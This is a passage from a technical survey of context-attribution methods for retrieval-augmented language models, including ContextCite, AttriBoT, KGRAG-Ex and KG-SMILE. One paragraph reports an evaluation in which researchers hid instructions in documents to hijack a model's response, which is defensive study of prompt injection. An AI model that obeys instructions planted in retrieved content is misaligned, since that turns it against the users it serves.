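ContextCite can also use the same runs to score each sentence of a long response separately, given the sentences before it. As a result, if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no sources, because the model can work out the age from its own first sentence.

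### Testing the scores

The method depends on sparsity, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested for it. They had Llama-3-8B summarize 1,000 news articles from CNN DailyMail and answer 1,000 Google queries from Natural Questions, each using a Wikipedia page. For every sentence of every response, they deleted the source sentences one at a time and counted a source as relevant if deleting it changed the response sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. The contexts averaged 32 sentences for CNN DailyMail and 103 for Natural Questions, but usually only a handful were relevant.

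This test probably undercounts because it makes only single deletions. It would miss a fact that is repeated elsewhere in the article, just as single deletions would miss all of Vela's triples.

The second test avoids that problem. The researchers fitted surrogates to different numbers of masks and measured the prediction error on held-out masks. The Lasso reached a low error with fewer masks than ordinary least squares did. Any user can run the same check, and the researchers recommend it to anyone who suspects that the effects aren't additive.

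To compare ContextCite with other methods, they used two measures. The top-$k$ log-probability drop deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sources from the full context:

$$\ln p(R\mid C,Q)-\ln p(R\mid C\setminus\text{top }k,\,Q)$$

A larger drop means the method found more influential sources. The other measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is computed on new random masks by adding up the scores of the sources each mask keeps. It is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities, so an LDS of 1 means the sums put all the masks in the right order.

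The researchers tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail and two question-answering datasets, TyDi QA and HotpotQA. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and the similarity of each source to the response. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller's *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) later repeated the comparison with other methods. They report that ContextCite on Llama-3-8B had an LDS of 0.97 on TyDi QA, 0.94 on CNN DailyMail and 0.87 on HotpotQA.

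These values are high, but they don't show that the effects are additive. The equal-weight Vela surrogate has an LDS of about 0.86 over its 16 masks, although its predictions for several of them are badly wrong and every leave-one-out effect is zero. The LDS is still high because the surrogate ranks every mask that preserves the answer above every mask that loses it, and rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors.

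The LDS also reveals little about how well ContextCite predicts the effect of small changes to the full context. When each of 98 sentences is kept with probability 1/2, nearly every mask keeps between 35 and 63 of them. ContextCite is fitted on such contexts, and the LDS tests it on more of them. The top-$k$ drop is a useful complement because it starts from the full context.

Planting a known cause gives a more direct test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, then checked whether ContextCite ranked the planted text first. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 90% and 85% of cases in two much smaller sets on Phi-3-mini. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarize an article, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused to summarize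 the article without the attack, so the score was probably right. However, planted instructions are easy to identify because they have a strong effect and no copies.

### Facts that the model already knows

A low score can mean that a sentence was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. Trinh and colleagues separated these cases by training three models on cybersecurity documents and scoring the same passages before and after training. ContextCite's scores shifted downwards, and the rankings also changed, with agreement between 0.39 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers then adapted ContextCite and three other methods to identify the passages whose content the model had learned, but all four did about as well as guessing.

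Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, reached a similar result without any training. They replaced a value, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value must have read it in the passages, while one that repeats the original value is answering from memory. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 35 of 426 clear cases. ContextCite, with 64 masks, barely separated these from the others, with an AUROC of 0.507 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Leave-one-out scores were slightly better, at 0.541 to 0.667 across six models.

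Replacement therefore provides information that deletion doesn't, and it should be easier in a graph than in prose. A program can change (France, capital, Paris) to (France, capital, Lyon), along with every other triple that states the same fact, without rewriting any sentences.

### Reducing the cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that explaining a response with 32 masks takes 32 times as much compute as generating the response. This estimate is pessimistic, since scoring a text usually takes less compute than generating it, but the extra compute matters for a service that has to explain every answer.

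Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, went back to leave-one-out effects and looked for cheap approximations. Exact effects take one forward pass for the full context and one more for each source. AttriBoT reduces this cost in three main ways:

- **Caching.** A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the tenth sentence doesn't affect its computations for the first nine. Storing and reusing them should halve the work, and in practice made it about 1.6 times faster.
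- **Hierarchical deletion.** The program deletes whole paragraphs first, keeps those with the largest effects, and tests individual sentences only within them. On HotpotQA, the effect of deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects.
- **Proxy models.** A small model scores the large model's response. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the effects measured on an 8-billion-parameter relative had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones, and those from a 1-billion-parameter relative 0.88.

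Combining these made the calculation more than 300 times faster. In their tests, AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation, but they defined accuracy as agreement with exact leave-one-out effects, which ContextCite doesn't try to estimate. Trinh and colleagues found that each method tends to do well on the measure that resembles it. ContextCite had the higher LDS on all three of their models. On TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, deleting AttriBoT's top source caused the larger drop for Qwen3-8B, but deleting ContextCite's top source caused the larger drop for Llama 3 8B. Exact leave-one-out scores always identify the source whose deletion has the largest effect, so the Llama result means that AttriBoT's approximations must sometimes choose the wrong source.

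AttriBoT also inherits the problem with redundant facts: if two paragraphs state the same thing, the hierarchical search may discard both.

Another approach does most of the computation in advance. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) used random deletions on 2,000 examples to learn which of a model's attention heads, the parts that link each token to earlier ones, best predict the effect of a deletion. This took about 64,000 forward passes. Explaining a new response then took less than half the time of one forward pass, and the results were about as good as those of a separate regression with many masks.

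### Estimating every deletion at once

None of these methods comes with a guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, provide one for leave-one-out effects, under an assumption about the model. They replace the on-off mask with a dial $w_i$ for each piece of text, which weakens the attention that the model can pay to it. At 0 the piece is fully present, and at 1 it is gone. The log-probability of the response becomes a smooth function $\phi(w)$, and its value after deleting piece $i$ alone is a Taylor series around the full prompt:

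$$\phi(e_i)=\phi(0)+\partial_i\phi(0)+T^{(2)}_{ii}+T^{(3)}_{iii}+\cdots$$

Here $e_i$ sets dial $i$ to 1 and the others to 0, and $T^{(r)}$ contains the $r$-th derivatives divided by $r!$. The standard algorithm for training neural networks gives the first two terms for all pieces at once. The later terms are harder because $T^{(2)}$ alone has $n^2$ entries for $n$ pieces. The algorithm avoids computing them all by drawing a list $g$ of random complex numbers, one for each piece, and finding the product $T^{(2)}g$, which takes little more work than a gradient. It then multiplies entry $i$ by $\bar g_i$, the complex conjugate of $g_i$. On average this gives

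$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar g_i\,(T^{(2)}g)_i\big]=\sum_j T^{(2)}_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\bar g_i g_j]=T^{(2)}_{ii}$$

because the terms with $j\neq i$ cancel out. One random list, or "sketch", therefore gives a noisy estimate for every piece, and the same trick works for higher orders. The algorithm combines several sketches after discarding extreme values, and deletes the pieces with the noisiest estimates directly.

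The assumption, called stability, is that for every $B>0$

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

where the left side is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $\alpha(B)$ doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Higher-order terms must therefore shrink quickly, and only a limited number of pieces can have large ones, however long the text is. Under this condition, the algorithm estimates every leave-one-out effect to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls to the model. The length of the context doesn't appear in that expression. Liaw and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound: an algorithm with the same kind of access can't do better by more than a constant factor.

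That constant matters in practice. With the settings used in the proof, an $\varepsilon$ of 1/16 and a 90% chance of success require about 12,800 calls, so direct deletion takes fewer calls for any prompt with fewer pieces than that. The settings are probably much more cautious than necessary, but each call also takes more computation than an ordinary pass, and the method requires access to the model's gradients and attention.

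In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered a question about the colour of a ceramic coating using 12 short news items, one of which said that the coating turns blue when heated. The researchers deleted that item directly and sketched the other 11, using eight sketches in each of 128 trials. The estimated size of the Taylor terms fell over the first four orders, as expected under stability, and the estimates varied less than those of an older sketching method. But the experiment used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how the terms behave as contexts get longer. Liaw and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that 12 ordinary deletions might have been faster.

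### Treating triples as sources

ContextCite should work on a retrieved graph if each triple is treated as a source, but this is an inference, as there seems to be no published test. *Towards Verifiable Generation* (2023) already writes retrieved subgraphs into prompts as separate triples, such as [Artemisia Gentileschi - place of birth - Rome], and asks the model to cite them, so the format is no obstacle. The masks, the probability of the original response, the Lasso and the held-out test should all carry over unchanged. The sparsity assumption probably holds too, since Canedo found that most triples in a prompt make no difference to accuracy.

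Deleting triples from a knowledge graph may even have fewer side effects than deleting sentences from a text. Deleting "Charlie lives in New York" from a paragraph may make the "He" in the next sentence seem to refer to somebody else. Triples avoid this problem because they name their entities.

The savings in computation matter less, because retrieved graphs are usually small. For fifty triples, computing exact leave-one-out effects takes 51 passes, about as many as a typical ContextCite run, so sketching offers no advantage.

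The main concern is additivity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear surrogate to fail when many sources contain the same information, and graphs often contain a fact twice, once in each direction. They also got lower LDS values when they used single words as sources, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do. Triples may have the same problem, since a sentence can contain a chain of reasoning that a graph splits into several triples. Even on text, Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite's rankings were only moderately stable when they increased the number of masks from 64 to 128.

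Deleting half of the sources also usually breaks paths made of several triples. If an answer requires a chain of four triples, only one mask in 16 keeps all of them, and there is a 13% chance that none of 32 masks does. In that case the regression has no example of the complete path to learn from. If the score is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, each triple gets a coefficient of only 0.125 even with unlimited masks, although deleting any one of them loses the right answer.

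Keeping each triple with a higher probability $p$ helps with chains, because each link in a chain of $k$ triples scores $p^{k-1}$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the score of each link in the four-step chain from 0.125 to 0.51. But each of two interchangeable facts scores $1-p$, so the same change lowers their scores from 0.5 to 0.2. An experimenter who doesn't know whether the graph contains chains or copies could run both settings and compare the scores. A triple whose score rises with $p$ probably belongs to a chain, and one whose score falls probably has a substitute.

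## KGRAG-Ex: deleting parts of a path in medical questions

A simpler approach is to delete one component at a time, which requires no random masks or regression. Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2024) did this with ordinary retrieved text in *RAG-Ex*, and other researchers then adapted the method to paths in a medical knowledge graph.

### Deleting sentences

RAG-Ex splits the prompt into sentences or words and makes one altered copy of the prompt for each. The language model answers every copy, and RAG-Ex compares each new answer with the original answer. The less similar the new answer is, the higher that sentence or word's score. RAG-Ex needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed models that don't report token probabilities.

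Users of the *RAG-Ex* software can delete a sentence, insert random words, replace the sentence's entities with random words, reorder it, or swap words for antonyms or synonyms. They can compare answers by embedding similarity, either of two string-similarity measures, or a count of shared word sequences. All four would probably give too little weight to a change in one decisive word, such as from "Paris" to "Madrid".

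Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* that plain deletion gave the most intuitive explanations of the strategies they tried. To measure this, they asked people to mark the parts of the input they thought were significant, and the scores for generated answers agreed with these marks with an F1 of 76.9%. This is evidence that the explanations look reasonable, but the people marking the text couldn't see what influenced the model. If a model answers "Paris" from memory, a reader will still mark the sentence that names the capital, and a correct score of zero for that sentence will count as an error.

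Users also rated the explanations 3.42 for completeness and 3.45 for correctness, compared with 3.98 and 4.04 for a method that uses the model's internals. The original abstract describes the two kinds of method as almost on a par, which seems to understate the gap.

### From a question to a path

Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, delete parts of a graph they built from StatPearls, a large collection of medical articles. A language model read the articles in chunks, extracted triples, and labelled each entity by type, such as disease, symptom or treatment. Each triple also includes the name of its source article. To limit the cost, they used only part of the collection, which still gave them 53,411 entities and 133,287 edges.

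The system answers a multiple-choice question in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the entities in the question, and a program matches them to nodes in the graph.
2. The program finds the shortest paths between those nodes.
3. It turns each path into a short paragraph.
4. The language model reads the paragraphs and picks an option.

To explain the choice, the program deletes one node, edge or sub-path (normally a single triple) and has the model choose again. A component counts as important if the chosen option changes. This is a leave-one-out effect with exact match as the response score. Exact match works better here than with free text because the model can't reword an option, but it still doesn't detect changes in confidence.

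The paths connect the entities in the question to each other but need not lead to the answer, whereas the path in Canedo's experiments always ended at the correct answer. If the graph has no path between the entities, the system uses ordinary text retrieval, and there is nothing to delete.

It is also not entirely clear what a deletion changes. Balanos and colleagues describe the paragraphs both as the model's context and as a guide for retrieving documents. If the paragraphs guide retrieval, a deletion could also change which documents reach the model.

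### The pulmonary hypoplasia question

Balanos and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about a baby whose kidneys never formed. This left too little amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), and as a result the baby's lungs are underdeveloped (pulmonary hypoplasia). The question asks whether doctors would classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The system retrieved a path of two triples that meet at persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition in which the blood pressure in a newborn's lungs stays too high:

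- (pulmonary hypoplasia, is risk factor for, persistent pulmonary hypertension)
- (persistent pulmonary hypertension, has risk factor, oligohydramnios)

With the path intact, the model chose "an association". The paper reports one deletion of each type:

| Deleted | What remains | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both triples | An association |
| The middle node | Two relations with a gap between them | A sequence |
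| "Has risk factor" | The first triple, and two entities with no relation between them | A sequence |
| The second triple | The first triple | An association |

The system then presents persistent pulmonary hypertension to the user as the most important condition for answering the question. A doctor would naturally assume that the condition supports the answer.

However, the answer was wrong. The question comes from the medical genetics part of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and the answer key gives "a sequence". In genetics, a sequence is a chain of problems that follow from one initial defect, which fits this case. StatPearls describes the same chain, from missing kidneys to underdeveloped lungs, in its article on the condition, known as Potter syndrome or Potter sequence. Deleting the "most important condition" therefore corrected the model's answer. The node was influential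 because it led the model to the wrong answer, but the message to the user doesn't show this. It would have been more useful to tell the user that the model chooses "a sequence" without this node.

The last row of the table is harder to explain because deleting only the relation changes the answer, but deleting the whole triple that contains it does not. If the model had answered "an association" because of the information in the second triple, the larger deletion should have changed the answer too. The model may have reacted to broken text rather than to the missing fact, since the two smaller deletions can leave fragments such as a relation with nothing on one side. Deleting a whole triple avoids this problem because the remaining triples are still complete.

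The model may also have been close to undecided. The file with the answer key records the probabilities that one unnamed model gave to the four options, and they range only from 0.12 to 0.25. For a model like that, almost any change to the prompt could change the choice. It would have helped to ask the question several times with the path intact, to see how often the choice changes by itself, and to ask it with no path. If the model chooses "a sequence" without a path, the retrieval caused the error.

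The ranking of nodes may also be biased toward the middle of the path. The technical version of the explanation attributes two changes of answer to persistent pulmonary hypertension and one to oligohydramnios. These figures match the table if deleting a relation counts toward both entities it connects. Under that rule, five of the seven possible deletions count toward the middle node of this path, and only three count toward each end node. The middle node would therefore tend to rank first even if every deletion were equally likely to change the answer.

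### What the experiments counted

Balanos and colleagues then applied the deletions to questions from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from medical entrance exams:

| Dataset | Node | Edge | Sub-path | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 41 | 30 | 57 | 128 |
| MMLU | 6 | 8 | 23 | 37 |

The paper calls the totals "perturbation examples", but the three figures in each row add up exactly to the total, so the totals must count only the cases in which something changed. The table doesn't give the number of deletions tried. On MedMCQA, 128 changes from 200 deletions would mean the answers were extremely fragile, while 128 from 20,000 would mean the graph hardly mattered.

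The comparison between types is more informative. Sub-paths came first on both datasets, as we would expect, since deleting a triple removes more text. They did not have the advantage of extra attempts, because a path with $n$ edges has $n$ triples, $n$ edges and $n+1$ nodes. Nodes came ahead of edges on MedMCQA and slightly behind on MMLU, where the figures are too small to mean much.

Three other findings concern which components were important:

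- **Position.** Deletions near the start of a path changed the answer more often than those in the middle or at the end. Balanos and colleagues explain this by noting that the start node usually comes from the question. But so does the end node, so this can't be the whole explanation. The model may simply give more weight to what it reads first.
- **Type of entity.** Diseases, symptoms and body parts caused the most changes. Diseases make up 31% of the entities in the graph and symptoms 18%, more than any other types, so they would probably come first even if the type made no difference. Body parts are more interesting, because they make up 12% of the graph and still ranked above treatments, at 15%.
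- **Centrality.** The important nodes tended to have either the most or the fewest connections of any on their path. The same was true of edges and their betweenness, which measures how many of the graph's shortest paths run through an edge. Sub-paths followed the pattern too, under a score that divides the edge's betweenness by the combined number of connections of its two nodes.

The centrality result may be due to the paths being short. If a path has two edges, like the one in the example, one always has the highest betweenness and the other the lowest, so every important edge is at an extreme. On a path with three nodes, two of the three are at an extreme. To check this, the researchers would need to compare the important components with all the components they deleted. The same comparison would improve the analysis of position and type.

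### The cost of an explanation

KGRAG-Ex needs fewer runs than RAG-Ex because a path has fewer parts than a text. On MMLU, an explanation took 20 calls to the language model on average, compared with 65 for RAG-Ex. On MedMCQA, it took 19 instead of 61. The number of tokens fell by a smaller proportion, from 4,032 to 2,112 on MMLU and from 3,661 to about 2,180 on MedMCQA.

Most of the difference in calls probably arises because the researchers had RAG-Ex delete five tokens at a time, whereas Sudhi and colleagues normally delete whole sentences when they explain generated answers. The RAG-Ex runs averaged about 62 tokens per call. If that figure covers the whole prompt, the text contained at most a few sentences, and deleting them one by one would have taken fewer calls than KGRAG-Ex did. The comparison also leaves out the work of building the graph, which required a language model to read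 thousands of chunks of text. It doesn't measure which explanations are more accurate, a question Li and colleagues take up when they compare XGRAG with RAG-Ex.

### When the model remembers the deleted fact

A deleted fact can score zero because the model can still answer from its parametric knowledge, as in the Louvre example. This could easily happen in KGRAG-Ex's experiments, since both sets of exam questions are public and cover standard medical knowledge.

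In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model can answer correctly without the deciding fact. They built graphs from the documents behind seven question-answering datasets, retrieved up to ten triples for each question, and removed every triple that contained the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, still correctly answered 51.6% of the questions in TriviaQA, 28.7% in Natural Questions, 18.0% in PopQA, and 13.4% in MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts. Some of these answers may be guesses or inferences from the remaining triples, so the figures don't measure memory alone. But for about half of the TriviaQA questions, deleting the triples that state the answer would probably not change the model's answer.

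How much a model can recall also depends on whether it reasons before answering. Qwen3-8B answered 50.9% of TriviaQA correctly when it responded directly and 60.1% when it reasoned step by step. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several steps, its accuracy rose from 14.4% to 40.8%. An experimenter who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore find large effects for triples that the deployed system, with reasoning on, could answer without.

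Ying and colleagues also tested the effect of adding triples instead of deleting them. They trained a model to write extra triples from memory, then gave these and the retrieved triples to a copy of the model without that training. The copy's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 40.9% on HotpotQA and from 13.4% to 20.0% on MuSiQue. Since the extra facts came from the same model, the copy presumably already contained many of them but had failed to recall them unaided. This suggests that a retrieved triple can matter because it prompts the model to recall other facts. Such a triple could get a high score even though it neither contains the answer nor forms part of a path to it.

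A single answer can also combine facts from the graph with facts from the language model's memory. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, give the example of asking which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for Best Actor. Many systems look up the directors in the graph but leave the language model to decide who is American, and it may wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British. In such a system, deleting Hooper's nationality from the graph would have no effect, but deleting his link to an actor could remove him from the answer.

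The usual control is to run the model without the graph. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) does this for a system tested on a complete graph and on one with 40% of the critical triples at risk of deletion, a setting that *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also uses. The model alone did much worse than the full system in both cases, so memory can't account for all of the system's accuracy. But an average over a dataset doesn't show which answers came from memory. To explain one answer, the experimenter has to ask that question without the graph. If the model gives the same answer, a deletion score of zero can't show whether the model used the fact when it was in the graph.

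### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

Replacing a fact with a false one, as Abbas and colleagues did with text, can give a different result from deleting it. The table shows what happens in the Louvre example if the experimenter either deletes (France, capital, Paris) or changes "Paris" to "Lyon":

| How the model answers | Fact deleted | Fact replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the graph and doesn't know the fact | Not "Paris", except by luck | "Lyon" |
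| Reads the graph but can fall back on memory | "Paris" | "Lyon" |
| Ignores the graph and answers from memory | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| Reads the graph but rejects what contradicts its memory | "Paris" | "Paris" |

Deleting a fact tests whether the answer stays the same without it, while replacing the fact tests whether its content can change the answer. Someone who maintains a graph may want to know both, because missing and wrong entries are different risks. For the model in the second row, a missing fact would do no harm, but a wrong one would lead to a wrong answer.

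Neither test separates the last two rows, because a model that ignores the graph and one that reads it but rejects an obvious falsehood both answer "Paris". Replacing a less familiar fact may help, since the model is less likely to reject a false date for a minor event than a false capital of France. Replacement also creates a conflict between the triple and the model's memory that didn't exist in the original run. If the answer changes to "Lyon", we know the model follows this triple when the two disagree, but it may have used either in the original run, when they agreed.

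The experimenter must also know what the new answer should be. This is easy for the capital of France, but no change to the path in the pulmonary hypoplasia question would make "a dysplasia" correct. Replacement therefore works best for triples that state the answer or form part of a chain leading to it.

Shared facts are another difficulty. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses 1,000 questions, each with an original path of triples and a false one, and puts the triples for all the questions into one database. One question may need the true version of a fact while another needs the false version. When the researchers allowed only one value for each combination of entity and relation, they could switch at most 356 of the 1,000 questions to their false versions. This matters less when an experimenter alters one retrieved subgraph at a time.

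When one fact in a chain is replaced, the model may also need a different fact from memory. Suppose an experimenter changes (Louvre, country, France) to (Louvre, country, Spain), and the retrieved subgraph doesn't include the capital of Spain. To answer "Madrid", the model has to override the memorized country and recall Spain's capital. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studies this combination by training models on an artificial knowledge graph and then contradicting one of its relations in the prompt. A model that answers "Paris" in the Louvre example may have read the altered triple but failed to combine it with the capital of Spain.

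### Do models follow an edited structure?

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a large replacement experiment on structures other than graphs. They had 12 models first write an intermediate structure, such as a marking checklist or a step-by-step record of a program's variables, and then give an answer. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the structure, for example by adding up the points on the checklist. They then edited the structure, asked again, and checked whether the new answer matched the edited structure.

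They report how often a model was consistent before the edit, and how often it was consistent both before and after. On three of the four datasets, the second figure was 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. This measure exaggerates the problem, though, because requiring two successes can only lower the score. Averaging the 12 models' results before and after the edit separately gives a more mixed picture:

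| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Checking claims | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Checking statements against tables | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The result for programs is the most relevant to memory. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave answers that matched its own record of the variables in 74% of cases, but matched the edited record in only 17%. It could work out the output from the program itself, so it presumably did that and ignored the edit. In chemistry grading, where the models needed the checklist more, the same model scored 83% both before and after the edit. The alternative source in these tasks is the rest of the prompt rather than the model's training, but the experimenter has the same problem. When a model has another way to reach an answer, the structure it is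 given can agree with that answer without having caused it.

Some of the failures were errors in applying the rule. Most of the inconsistency disappeared when the models were allowed to pass the structure to an external program that calculated the answer. Stronger instructions to follow the structure helped only a little.

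## KG-SMILE: how it turns graph deletions into importance scores

KGRAG-Ex deletes one component at a time, so it can't detect facts that substitute for each other. KG-SMILE, which Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues developed at the University of Hull, deletes random sets of triples and fits a regression to the results. It belongs to a family of methods that started with SMILE, a variant of LIME that differs in how it measures the distance between an altered input and the original.

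### Wasserstein distance

SMILE relies on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two collections of points are. If the points are piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn the first collection into the second, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

Suppose the first collection has points at 2 and 6, the second has points at 3 and 9, and each point holds half of the earth. The plan that takes the least work moves the earth at 2 to 3 and the earth at 6 to 9, so the distance is ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Moving the earth at 2 to 9 and the earth at 6 to 3 would take ½ × 7 + ½ × 3 = 5.

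For two collections of $n$ points, Wikipedia's *Wasserstein metric* gives the general form as a minimum over all ways of pairing them:

$$W_p=\min_{\tau}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert x_j-y_{\tau(j)}\rVert^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $\tau$ is a pairing, and $p$ sets how heavily long moves count; in the example, $p = 1$. If the collections differ in size, the plan can split a pile among several destinations. *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025) writes such a plan as a table of the amounts moved between each pair of points.

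The points can also be word embeddings, in which case the distance is called the word mover's distance. It is small if each word in one text has a close counterpart in the other, regardless of word order.

### From LIME to SMILE

Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, set out to fix two weaknesses of LIME: its explanations vary from run to run, and an abrupt local change in the model's output can distort them. For numerical data, SMILE generates altered inputs around the original, as LIME does, and then a small cluster of further inputs around each of those. It averages the model's predictions over each cluster and gives the cluster the weight

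$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{W^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between this cluster and one around the original input, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The rest is LIME's weighted regression.

For images, LIME and SMILE both delete patches of the picture. LIME's kernel compares the masks, so it gives the same weight to deleting a patch of sky and deleting a dog's face. SMILE compares the pictures themselves. Aslansefat (2025), in *From Machine Learning to Generative AI*, expects this to be more accurate because the kernel has more information.

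The evidence for that is thin. On one photograph of a dog, SMILE's explanation covered the dog better than LIME's on one measure (0.58 against 0.51) and slightly worse on a weighted version of it (0.0282 against 0.0289). SMILE took four to five minutes, compared with about one for LIME. It did much better than LIME on a biased model designed to fool explanation methods, assigning 32% of the total importance to an irrelevant feature, compared with LIME's 99.6%. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, did better still, at 25%.

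### Explaining generated text

gSMILE extends SMILE to language models. Its response score is the word mover's distance between the original output and the new one. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, delete or replace words in a prompt and also use the word mover's distance between the two prompts to set the kernel weight. With 32 altered versions of "What is the meaning of life?", the surrogate's weighted $R^2$ was about 0.7 for each of three models. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, applies the same method to instructions for editing images.

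This extension loses SMILE's averaging over clusters. gSMILE is defined as a comparison of the model's probability distributions over all possible outputs, but in practice it generates one text for the original prompt and one for each changed prompt, then compares their words. Generating several texts for each prompt would be closer to the definition and would show how much the output varies when the prompt stays the same. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) avoid generating new text because they consider it costly and noisy. They keep the original output fixed and use a smaller open model to calculate how probable it is after each change to the prompt.

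gSMILE tests whether each perturbation changed the output significantly and excludes those that didn't. This could seriously distort the importance scores, because the regression needs the deletions that leave the answer unchanged as much as those that change it. In the Vela example, the rule would discard every mask under which the model still answers "Tamsk". The remaining masks all have the same score, so every coefficient would be 0. KG-SMILE's published procedure doesn't include this test.

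### The diabetes graph

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues built their graph from the test portion of PrimeKGQA, a set of biomedical questions based on PrimeKG, a large medical knowledge graph. A program scored the triples by keyword, giving priority to "diabetes", "insulin" and "glucose" over terms such as "hyperglycemia". The keyword scoring probably explains why some entities have little to do with diabetes, such as "UDP-glucose:glycoprotein glucosyltransferase activity", an enzyme function involved in protein folding.

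The triples formed a graph with several separate pieces, and the researchers kept the top ten. They divided these by theme into ten numbered parts, with insulin-related processes in part 1 and complications of diabetes in part 10. Because no edge connects one piece to another, a question about one piece should rarely need facts from another. Interactions between pieces should therefore be less common than those between the triples in the Vela example, which makes this graph an easy case for a linear surrogate.

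The edges have no direction. This doesn't matter for a symmetrical relation such as "associated with", but an undirected "treats" edge doesn't show which entity is the drug.

To explain the answer to a question such as "What is insulin-like growth factor receptor binding associated with?", KG-SMILE goes through these steps:

1. The system answers the question using the whole graph.
2. A program removes a random set of triples, and the system answers again.
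3. The program embeds the original and reduced graphs and calculates their cosine similarity.
4. It compares the two answers using an inverse Wasserstein distance.
5. A kernel converts the graph similarity into a weight.
6. After 20 perturbations, a regression predicts the answer similarity from the deletions.
7. The program colours the graph according to the coefficients.

The researchers tried ordinary linear regression and Bayesian ridge regression, which estimates the strength of the ridge penalty from the data. They chose ordinary linear regression.

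The table shows where each method in the family measures distance:

| Method | What the kernel weight depends on | Response score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME for images | Cosine distance between masks | The classifier's prediction |
| SMILE for images | Wasserstein distance between images | The classifier's prediction |
| gSMILE | Word mover's distance between prompts | Word mover's distance between outputs |
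| KG-SMILE | Cosine similarity between graphs | Inverse Wasserstein distance between answers |

SMILE's innovation was to use the Wasserstein distance in the kernel. KG-SMILE goes back to cosine in the kernel and uses the Wasserstein distance only to compare the answers.

### Comparing the answers

The paper's formula for the distance between answers (its Equation 11) is, in simpler notation,

$$W_i=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert x_j-y_j\rVert^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

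where $x_j$ and $y_j$ are embeddings from the original answer and the new one. The minimum over pairings is missing. This formula always pairs the first item with the first and the second with the second.

The formula gives the correct distance of 2 if we list the points in the earlier example as (2, 6) and (3, 9), but it gives 5 if we list the second pair as (9, 3), although the points are the same. An answer that names the same two drugs in the opposite order would therefore seem to have changed. The formula never gives less than the true distance, because the true distance is the minimum over all pairings, including the fixed one that the formula uses. It also can't compare answers with different numbers of items.

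The problem disappears if each answer has a single embedding, since there is then only one possible pairing. But in that case the Wasserstein distance is just the straight-line distance between two points. If the embeddings also have length 1, as is common, that distance satisfies

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so it ranks the answers exactly as cosine similarity does. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues prefer Wasserstein to cosine because it captures differences between distributions. It can do that only if each answer supplies several points.

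The software could also make the opposite error. SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, has a function that calculates the Wasserstein distance between two lists of numbers. It treats each list as an unordered sample of values, so it gives a distance of 0 between the embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), although they point in very different directions.

### Why the inverse?

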